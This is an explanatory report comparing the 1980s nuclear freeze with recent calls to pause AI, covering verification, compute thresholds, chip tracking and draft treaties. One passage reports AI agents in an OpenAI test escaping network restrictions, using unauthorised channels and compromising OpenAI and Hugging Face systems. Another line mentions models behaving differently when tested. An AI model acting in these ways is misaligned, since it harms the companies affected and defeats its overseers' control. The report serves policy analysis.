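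This reasoning assumes that a country caught cheating would face consequences. The federation expected the United States to return to the arms race "with a vengeance", but a participant at its hearings admitted that nobody knew what Washington would do about evidence of minor cheating. The Heritage Foundation thought a government that still wanted the treaty would tend to explain such evidence away. It pointed to SALT I, the 1972 agreements on strategic arms. When American representatives raised suspected violations in the commission the agreements had set up for this purpose, the Soviets denied them and the Americans eventually dropped the matter. But Duckett remembered the two sides settling such questions bluntly and quickly in the same commission.

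### Submarines, spare parts and bombers

Paine and Karas left several decisions open, including whether to allow replacement submarines. Submarines wear out, so a freeze without a replacement rule would slowly disarm whichever side had the older fleet. Forsberg proposed letting each side replace old submarines one for one, as long as the new ones carried only existing missiles. The 1983 House resolution addressed this by declaring that submarines were not delivery systems.

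The model freeze would close the final assembly plants for missiles but let other factories keep making and installing components, because existing missiles needed maintenance. In its own introduction, the federation questioned what such a ban would mean in practice. A country with a steady supply of new parts could rebuild an old missile piece by piece, and inspectors would then have to judge whether it was still the same missile.

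The hardest cases were "dual-capable" weapons, which can carry nuclear or conventional explosives. They included many fighter aircraft, artillery pieces and short-range missiles, as well as cruise missiles, which are small, pilotless and hard to count. Neither superpower was going to stop making fighters, so the model freeze would have capped their numbers and nuclear payloads but let each side replace old fighters with newer ones, one for one. Forsberg had considered a similar rule and two alternatives: allowing new aircraft only if they could not carry nuclear weapons, or controlling only the warheads.

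Negotiators had struggled with a much smaller version of the problem in the SALT II talks of the 1970s. The Soviet Union used some of its Bear and Bison bombers for reconnaissance and naval missions, so the two sides needed complex rules to decide which of these aircraft counted as bombers. They agreed to look for visible differences related to an aircraft's mission. Critics doubted that this would work for fighters or cruise missiles.

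### Can a broader ban be easier to check?

Freeze supporters argued that a total ban was easier to verify than a partial one. If a treaty allows 200 new missiles a year, inspectors have to agree on what to count and then count it, whereas under a freeze the first new missile is evidence of a violation. A government that secretly built a missile would also have to make its warhead, train a crew and set up a chain of command, which would be suspicious if all such work were supposed to have stopped.

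Paul Warnke, who had been the chief American negotiator in the SALT talks, largely agreed. He told the hearings that outsiders could raise many more doubts about a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests than about a ban on all tests. A ban on flight tests of land-based missiles alone would leave a gap, since engineers usually begin testing submarine missiles from land. But he made an exception for production, because nobody had worked out procedures for checking a production ban. He thought inspectors would have to visit the factories at least once to confirm that they had been dismantled. So he would not say "without reservation" that a broader treaty was easier to verify.

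The physicist Richard Garwin, another supporter of arms control, told the panel that a comprehensive freeze was not feasible at the time because nobody had done the technical studies, which he expected to take about two years. He said the governments could sign a smaller package within months, made up of SALT II, a test ban and an end to making weapons material. He also warned about freezes with a fixed end date. If the freeze covered only deployment, each side could keep manufacturing weapons and have them ready to deploy when it expired. If it also covered manufacture, they could keep developing new ones. Either way, the pressure not to renew the freeze would be very strong.

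### Reagan's objections

The administration said that nobody could verify a freeze on all testing, production and deployment. It argued that even very intrusive inspections would give very little confidence in a ban on making warheads, and that the United States, as an open society, would keep its word while the Soviet Union might not. Some specialists who had supported the SALT treaties shared part of this concern. They thought technical solutions might exist but would require so much inspection that neither government would accept them.

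The Heritage Foundation added that satellites cannot show whether a missile in its silo has one warhead or a dozen. It also asked why freeze supporters had not written on-site inspection into their resolutions. The House included on-site inspection "as appropriate" in its 1983 resolution. The Soviet Union accepted "effective verification" in the proposal it took to the United Nations that October. It said verification would rely on each side's own instruments, a joint commission and "if necessary" further cooperative measures. The General Assembly endorsed the proposal by 84 votes to 19, but the administration dismissed it as propaganda, so nobody found out what inspections Moscow would have allowed.

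Reagan also objected that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority", which a freeze would make permanent. Supporters of the freeze replied that the two countries were roughly equal, and each camp could cite figures for its view. By the Heritage Foundation's count, the Soviet Union led by about 1.6 to 1 in missile launchers and bombers and by nearly 4 to 1 in the total weight its missiles could carry, while the United States led in warheads, with about 9,000 against 7,500. The imbalance was plainer in Europe, where the Soviets had about 600 intermediate-range missiles that could reach American allies. A freeze would have stopped the United States from deploying its planned counterpart.

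Under a freeze, negotiators do not have to agree on equal ceilings, but whatever balance exists on the day it begins becomes fixed. The start date therefore matters a great deal to a side that thinks it is behind. Other critics accepted that the forces were equal but still objected that a freeze would keep vulnerable missiles in service and block safer replacements. It would also have left the Soviet Union free to improve its air defences while American bombers aged. Warnke answered that American missile submarines faced no serious threat in the foreseeable future, and that bombers with cruise missiles could still get through.

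The arguments about verification and parity both depended on how much a small advantage mattered, a disagreement that better seismometers or satellites would not have settled. The federation estimated that 400 one-megaton bombs could devastate either country, and that each side could deliver that many even after a surprise attack. It therefore thought that a few dozen hidden warheads would change nothing and that imperfect monitoring was good enough. The administration believed that a Soviet advantage in accurate land-based missiles could tempt Moscow to strike first or blackmail Washington, so it wanted a much better chance of detecting cheating.

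### What the polls measured

An AP/NBC poll in April 1982 found 74 percent in favour of a freeze that both sides observed and could verify, with 18 percent against. A New York Times/CBS poll found 72 percent support. But when the pollsters asked about a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union with an advantage, the proportions roughly reversed, according to *Calling to Halt*.

Campaigners evidently expected fear of cheating to have a similar effect. Besides Willens's changes in California, they ran a television advertisement against Republican congressmen that promised "strict safeguards against cheating", as The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* showed. The large majorities supported a freeze between equals that nobody could secretly break. The experts disagreed about whether such a freeze was available, but a yes-or-no ballot question presupposed that it was.

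Public opinion of the movement itself was less favourable. In November 1982 Reagan said that foreign agents had helped to "instigate" it. Forsberg replied, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, that Reagan's main source appeared to be a *Reader's Digest* article with only three specific allegations. A TIME poll taken shortly after Reagan's televised appeal for the MX missile found that 32 percent of Americans considered the movement a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38 percent in June, although 51 percent opposed producing the missile.

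### What the campaign won

The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the freeze. Walter Mondale, the Democratic presidential candidate in 1984, promised to pursue it and lost to Reagan in a landslide. Supporters could easily see that they had failed to achieve what the ballot measures called for, because both countries went on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

Cortright argues that the campaign nevertheless changed Reagan's policy. Officials talked less freely about fighting a nuclear war, and the administration began to speak of arms control, before the reformer Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow in 1985. The timing fits this argument, since Reagan announced new talks on strategic weapons on 31 May 1982, less than three months after the freeze resolution reached Congress. He later negotiated large reductions with Gorbachev.

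The dates also fit the opposite explanation, that the Soviets made concessions because NATO deployed new missiles. The Heritage Foundation had predicted in 1982 that the Soviets would give up important weapons only in exchange for something, and noted that they had agreed to talks on European missiles after NATO decided to deploy its own. In 1987 the two countries signed a treaty abolishing their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, including American ones that a freeze in 1982 would have kept out of Europe. Warnke had disagreed with this reasoning, saying that the ability to build a weapon gave a negotiator more leverage than the weapon itself.

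The protest probably increased the political pressure on Reagan to negotiate, but it is much harder to show that it determined what he and Gorbachev agreed. The sociologist David Meyer, whose first book was about the campaign, credits both the movement and the new Soviet leader. His *Froze and reversed the arms race*, in Politics Outdoors, describes the outcome as "both less and more" than most activists had imagined and lets readers decide whether to call it a victory.

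Some activists thought the demand had been too modest from the start. One of them, responding to a retrospective by Waging Nonviolence, complains that the freeze led Americans to accept arms control instead of disarmament. He still meets former supporters who considered the retirement of old warheads a victory and are shocked to learn that the United States is rebuilding its capacity to make new ones.

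The Arms Control Association's *Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race* (2025) revives the freeze formula, asking the nuclear-armed states for "a mutual and verifiable halt to the deployment and development" of more nuclear weapons. It does not define where development begins, and much of that work takes place in laboratories and on computers, where satellites can observe even less than they could at Soviet factories in 1982.

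## Calls to pause or freeze AI development

The best-known call to halt AI development is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published it on 22 March 2023, the month OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree on a pause quickly. The letter has collected 31,810 signatures.

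Like the nuclear freeze, the letter asked people to stop an activity. The six-month period would have been easy to check, although "at least" left the end date open. The limit on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" was much harder to check, because nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. A laboratory about to start a training run could not have known for certain whether the pause applied to it.

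Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute answered this objection in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). It said most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above "some threshold", which it did not specify. On the same page, it described the demand as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test from "more powerful".

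The letter called for a verifiable pause but did not specify who would verify it. It asked developers and policymakers to work on "oversight and tracking" of large pools of computing power during the pause, so the means of checking the pause would have arrived after it began. The institute also had trouble verifying the letter's signatures, because the letter reached social media early and some people maliciously added other people's names.

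The pause was meant to give laboratories and outside experts time to write shared safety protocols that would make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute admitted that the wider work would take longer than six months, and hoped a pause would build the political will for it. A laboratory could therefore have paused for the full six months and then resumed training with neither the protocols nor the wider work finished.

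The laboratories did not pause. Fortune (2023) reported that Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" that would delay useful applications in health, education and food, and saw no realistic way to implement it. An Anthropic spokesperson said only that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety. The institute could point to some political effects in the week of the letter, when UNESCO called on governments to adopt a global ethical framework for AI and an advocacy group asked the American trade regulator to stop new GPT releases.

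### PauseAI's proposal

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, filled in much of what the letter had left out. It wants a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it met any one of three tests:

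- it has more than 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP
- people expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's

An inspector with access to the developer could check the first two tests. The third again depends on a prediction, and because meeting any one test is enough, a developer could not settle the matter by showing that its model was small. The proposal also gives the agency the power to approve training runs above a size threshold. Its example is a billion parameters, a thousandth of the size used in the first test.

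PauseAI lists many ways to look for forbidden training runs, including tracking chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting data centers and chip factories, and rewarding whistleblowers. It points out that very few companies make advanced AI chips, which makes global oversight easier.

The pause would last until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI accepts that the safety problem may have no solution, in which case people who signed up for a pause would be supporting a permanent ban on training these systems.

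The reference to GPT-4 became outdated. A later version of the proposal, dated 4 February (PauseAI, 2025), instead calls for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". That wording will not go out of date, but it gives inspectors a less specific standard to check against.

PauseAI also expects training to become cheaper, perhaps until someone can build a dangerous model on consumer hardware. It says governments should then consider restricting the publication of new training algorithms and limiting improvements in computer chips. The nuclear freeze had a similar problem with spare parts. A ban on one activity can be stated briefly, but enforcing it can mean controlling the many other activities that one depends on.

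*Coordinated Pausing* proposes instead that AI developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This ties the pause to the danger, but only if everyone agrees on the tests and the models do not behave differently when tested.

### Pausing if everyone else does

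Some campaigners have asked for less than a pause. During a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, a protester named Trazzi asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that he would halt development if the other companies did. Trazzi told Dazed that he had looked for something Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks".

In San Francisco, the group Stop the AI Race demands that the chief executive of every major laboratory publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory in the world "credibly does the same". On 11 July 2026 its supporters marched from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, writes that he joined because of the "elegance" of this demand and would have stayed away from a march about AI being bad in general.

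Supporters can easily check whether a chief executive has made the promise, and they could keep a list of names and tick off those who have. The promise also counters the usual excuse that no company can risk stopping alone.

But even if every company made the promise, none would have to stop training. If five major laboratories signed, all five could keep their word by pausing together or by continuing to train, since in the second case the condition for pausing would never be met. A laboratory would break its promise only if it kept training after the other four had stopped. Someone would still have to set a date for everyone to stop, and someone would have to judge whether the others had "credibly" done so.

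The marches for this demand have been small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that a Stop the AI Race protest in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men. More than 300 people marched in London on 28 February to ask chief executives to back a pause publicly. PauseAI (2026), whose British branch helped organise the march, called it the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI.

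### From "pause" to "pace"

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during a test at OpenAI. According to Yeni Şafak, they communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* says the attack went on for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm.

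Later that month more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, so that governments and companies would have the option of slowing down later. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, although the OECD titled its account of the letter *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026).

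In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures and admired how the drafters had obtained them. The drafters separated preparing for a slowdown from ordering one, avoided the word "pause", and did not spell out the dangers in full, so people who disagreed about all three could sign. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter. The congressional freeze resolutions of the 1980s gained votes in a similar way, by leaving the timing to the governments.

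Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* welcomed the letter but found it inadequate. Its writer had long recommended that governments "build a pause button", but came to think the idea appealed to people mainly because no one could object to it. It is also hard to tell whether the government has met the letter's demands, since officials could fund some research on verification and say they had done what the employees asked.

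In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive joined the calls for restraint. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was not proposing to halt training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope that slowing down might buy "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He proposed three steps:

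1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices, examine how it trains models and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

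Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. This is the easiest part of the plan to check, because outsiders can find out whether a company has let evaluators in. The evaluators could then confirm whether the company had stopped a particular training run, which the public would otherwise have to take on trust.

A slower pace is much harder to check than a stop. An outsider would need a way to measure capability and an agreed rate to compare its growth with. An "extra year or two" is measured against a schedule that only the companies know, and even they may be wrong about it. For seismologists, the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was likewise harder to check than a complete ban.

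Public releases may be a poor guide to AI progress. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did this would seem to outsiders to have slowed down, while its staff might be using ever more capable models, including to build the next ones, which is what worried Amodei.

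In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to go public. Governments showed little enthusiasm either. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

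In November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps by Anthropic. Mowshowitz began his review, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by asking what pacing the frontier means and what concrete steps it requires.

### "Freeze AI Now"

The nonprofit Irreplaceable borrowed directly from the nuclear campaign. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions founded it, and it launched in August 2026. It called a national walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", with partners including Public Citizen, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race. In *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, Irreplaceable reminds readers that experts had called the nuclear freeze naive, that a million people filled Central Park in 1982, and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink".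 It also quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who had just introduced a bill that included a temporary pause.

The organisers wanted to freeze "AI development". WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause* describes a freeze on new development that would last until the public has more say in how AI is used, a share in its economic benefits, and stronger safety protections. FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* gives almost the same conditions and credits Irreplaceable for its information, but reports that the students want to freeze the construction of data centers.

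Local organisers added demands of their own:

- In Denver, one told Denver7 that he wanted "a statewide moratorium" and guardrails for data centers.
- At Florida A&M, students were most concerned about surveillance.
- In Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026), an organiser asks for a freeze until there are stronger safety measures and public oversight, while the head of the state teachers' union calls for "schools, not screens".

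Events took place in about 50 cities and campuses, but reporters described small crowds. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens at one New York campus. The Central Park rally had drawn at least 750,000 people. However, Forsberg's Call had been circulating for about two years by the time of that rally, while Irreplaceable was only about two months old when the AI events took place.

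The nuclear freeze defined what had to stop more clearly than calls to freeze AI development do. Forsberg named three activities (testing, production and deployment), the weapons they applied to, and the two governments that had to stop. Specialists still argued plenty, but about where production begins and whether a satellite could see it. "AI development" could mean training the largest models, improving existing ones or building data centers, and each of these would need a different inspector.

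Forsberg's freeze was also mutual, which reassured Americans who feared falling behind. The walkout's demand was addressed to American politicians and companies, and its conditions for ending the freeze are matters of political judgement. One supporter might think a new federal law gives the public "a say", while another might want a referendum.

Irreplaceable's longer-term aims are different again. It campaigns for "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and says the slowdown means preventing AI systems that pose existential risks. Under the timetable in its *Our Plan*, binding federal rules would be in force by 1 January 2030, more than three years after a walkout that demanded a freeze "now".

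The group's lawyers made a more exact demand. In November its education fund and three other organisations sued in San Francisco, arguing that the companies were causing a public nuisance. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that they want an order barring five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI) from building or releasing new models. A judge would still have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, but unlike protesters, a court can order companies to hand over documents.

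### Arguments for and against a plain pause

The main argument for a simple pause is that anyone can understand it. Forsberg thought most people avoided campaigns about single weapons because these involved "technical and quantitative arguments". The Nation's *Freeze AI!* makes the same case about AI, and argues that critics of the technology have relied too much on "wonky proposals" and private influence. It says people do not need to understand linear algebra to object to companies replacing them. PauseAI cites American polls in which 64 to 69 percent favoured a pause. A joint pause might even suit the companies, since the Future of Life Institute believed in 2023 that the laboratories would like one but felt too much competitive pressure to stop alone.

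Critics can reply that people who agree on a pause may disagree about what should stop. The institute's answer was that only a few companies could train the largest models, so a pause on their biggest training runs would be a narrow and specific rule. That answer was stronger in 2023 than it is today, because developers now get more of their gains after the first training run. A pause on only large runs would not stop those gains, and a pause on all development would require inspectors to monitor engineers' daily work.

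The end of a pause is also difficult to define. A fixed period is easy to check, but Richard Garwin's warning about temporary nuclear freezes applies to it. During a six-month halt in training, companies could keep buying chips and improving their algorithms, then start a larger run the day it expired. A pause "until it is safe" avoids this but requires someone to decide what counts as safe. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the European Union in partnership with PauseAI, gives two different end points. In one passage the pause lasts until companies prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe, and in another "until a global treaty is drafted", which could happen without any system becoming safer.

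Another objection is that other countries would catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for that, which is plausible but doesn't answer the objection to a longer pause. PauseAI tells individual countries to pause immediately, but concedes that national pauses might fail and leave an uncooperative country to build the first human-level AI. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips while American companies slow down. The AI Futures Project, a research group, would rather have the United States and China pause together for a couple of years, with checks against cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* calls some of those checks "pretty far-out" and says the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale".

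A pause might also delay AI's benefits. Amodei, who wants to slow down, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so on his view even a short delay could lead to more deaths. Supporters of a pause reply that people could keep using existing models. Semafor's writer agrees that these could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped at once, as long as companies kept building data centers, which many of the people who walked out on 20 October also wanted to stop.

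## Training-compute thresholds

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the nearest thing AI has to a warhead count. An operation is the same in every country, and performing a very large number of them takes thousands of expensive chips. Heim and Koessler add that a limit on compute is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts training compute to stay under it will generally end up with a weaker model, which is part of the limit's purpose. More compute also costs more, so a high limit mostly doesn't affect universities and small firms.

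An inspector can find a warhead years after it was built, but a training run ends. The chips are then used for other work, and the finished model's weights do not show how many operations produced them. In this respect training compute is more like the yield of a nuclear test, which someone has to measure at the time or estimate later.

### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models the estimate takes one line:

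C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

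Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N counts only the parameters in use. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total.

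A second method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe both methods. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports one of the Commission's examples, a small model that took 370,000 hours on H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly half the chip's rated speed. Chips lose the rest mainly because they wait for data from memory and from one another. An inspector with both the model's size and the chip records could use one estimate to check the other.

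The hardware method also shows how big a run of 10²⁶ operations is. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. A hundred days has 8.64 million seconds, so the developer needs about 29,000 chips to finish in that time. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 2,900 chips over the same period, and one of 10²⁴ about 290.

### The European and American lines

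The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk", its term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced general-purpose models. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the count covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

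A company whose model crosses the threshold, or that expects it to, must notify the Commission within two weeks and explain how it estimated the compute, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The company can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on features such as its number of parameters and the quality of its data.

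A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine which models count as general-purpose. Training a model with about a billion parameters on a large dataset takes about this much compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of these models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of their training data.

The EU began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some of these requests were about safety and security and went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory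 Powers* notes that the Commission has not named the recipients.

The American threshold was ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers had to notify the government, share test results and report how they protected the model's weights from theft. Owners of computing clusters above a certain speed had to report the clusters as well. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California has since put the 10²⁶ figure into state law.

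The compute used to train Llama 3 405B falls between the European and American thresholds, so only the European rule would have imposed duties on Meta. Neither rule would have stopped Meta from training the model, so neither amounts to a freeze.

### How outsiders could check

Under the EU's rule, the regulator starts from the company's own estimate of training compute. Governments that agreed on a cap would want better evidence about one another. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into watching a country's declared chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones.

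New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could therefore set up a registry in which owners record each chip's location and report every sale. The registry is still a proposal, though Scher and Thiergart think setting it up would take less than a year. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the private research group Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

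To cover developers who rent chips, cloud providers would identify their large customers and tell the regulator how much computing each one used. Only two of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require providers to check who their customers are.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors at a data center could compare the chips' serial numbers with the registry and examine activity logs and records of training runs. They could also rerun part of a declared training job to see whether it gives the same result. Inspections have a long history in arms control, but no international agreement yet provides for inspections of AI.

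On-chip mechanisms are further off. In one design, a chip would stop working unless the regulator renewed its licence. Another, known as FlexHEG, would add a device to each chip to confirm compliance with the rules without revealing what the developer is training.

Existing satellites can photograph data centers. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, so it needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. They caution that this is a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a government trying to hide a site might succeed even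 with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records are less conclusive. A utility would notice a steady 10-megawatt load, but that load could come from a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter. Foreign inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation.

How much these limits matter depends on where the cap is set. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach three possible caps, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

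| Chips | Visible to satellites, if nobody hides them? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | Doubtful | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | No | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |

A lower cap on training compute leaves a larger safety margin but is harder to verify. Secretly training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would require either a site that satellites can probably see or a very long time. A developer could exceed 10²⁴ operations in a month with 1,000 chips, which satellites might well miss.

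### MIRI's draft treaty

The proposal closest to a nuclear freeze comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It sorts training runs by size:

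- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must first hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China, who must be present at the site, then have to approve the run in writing.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.

As in the nuclear freeze, people could keep what already exists. They could go on using current models, but the cap is low enough that nobody could train new ones on the same scale. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The cap is low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. The proposal limits compute as a substitute for limiting what a model can do, which nobody can reliably predict before training.

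The draft also addresses how much a country may improve what it already has, a problem that troubled the designers of the nuclear freeze. Any further training of an existing model counts as post-training, which is capped at 10²³ FLOP.

To make these limits enforceable, the treaty also controls chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have to register all such groups within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. They would also have to give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips, and a broken chip would still count until inspectors certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running efficiently in a fast, low-precision mode, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared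 cluster of the permitted size could therefore easily reach the lower threshold, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

Sixteen chips are far too few for a satellite to find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to locate, but they are uncertain about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. For small clusters, they rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and the police. These could work well against a private company, but much less well if the government is hiding the chips. For that case, the draft proposes intelligence gathering and "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites.

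On-chip mechanisms might one day make it unnecessary to gather chips in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms secure enough to use between rival states would take two to five years to develop. More than a year after that estimate, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress.

The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, because otherwise developers could improve their models without using more compute. This ban is the hardest part of the treaty to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But an interviewer has to judge what a person has been working on, which is much less certain than counting chips.

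The halt might last for decades. It could end once researchers had, among other things, a several-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would judge whether that had happened. Scher and colleagues accept that governments currently lack the will to sign such a treaty, and suggest building up to it in stages.

People who want a cap do not agree on the number either. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that name one. MIRI's is the lowest at 10²⁴, another sets the cap at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's. One of those two, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve.

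### How a fixed line ages

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. The table applies this rate to a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute when a regulator sets its threshold at that amount. The last column assumes a rate twice as fast.

| Years later | Compute for the same ability, falling 3× a year | Compute for the same ability, falling 6× a year |
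|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

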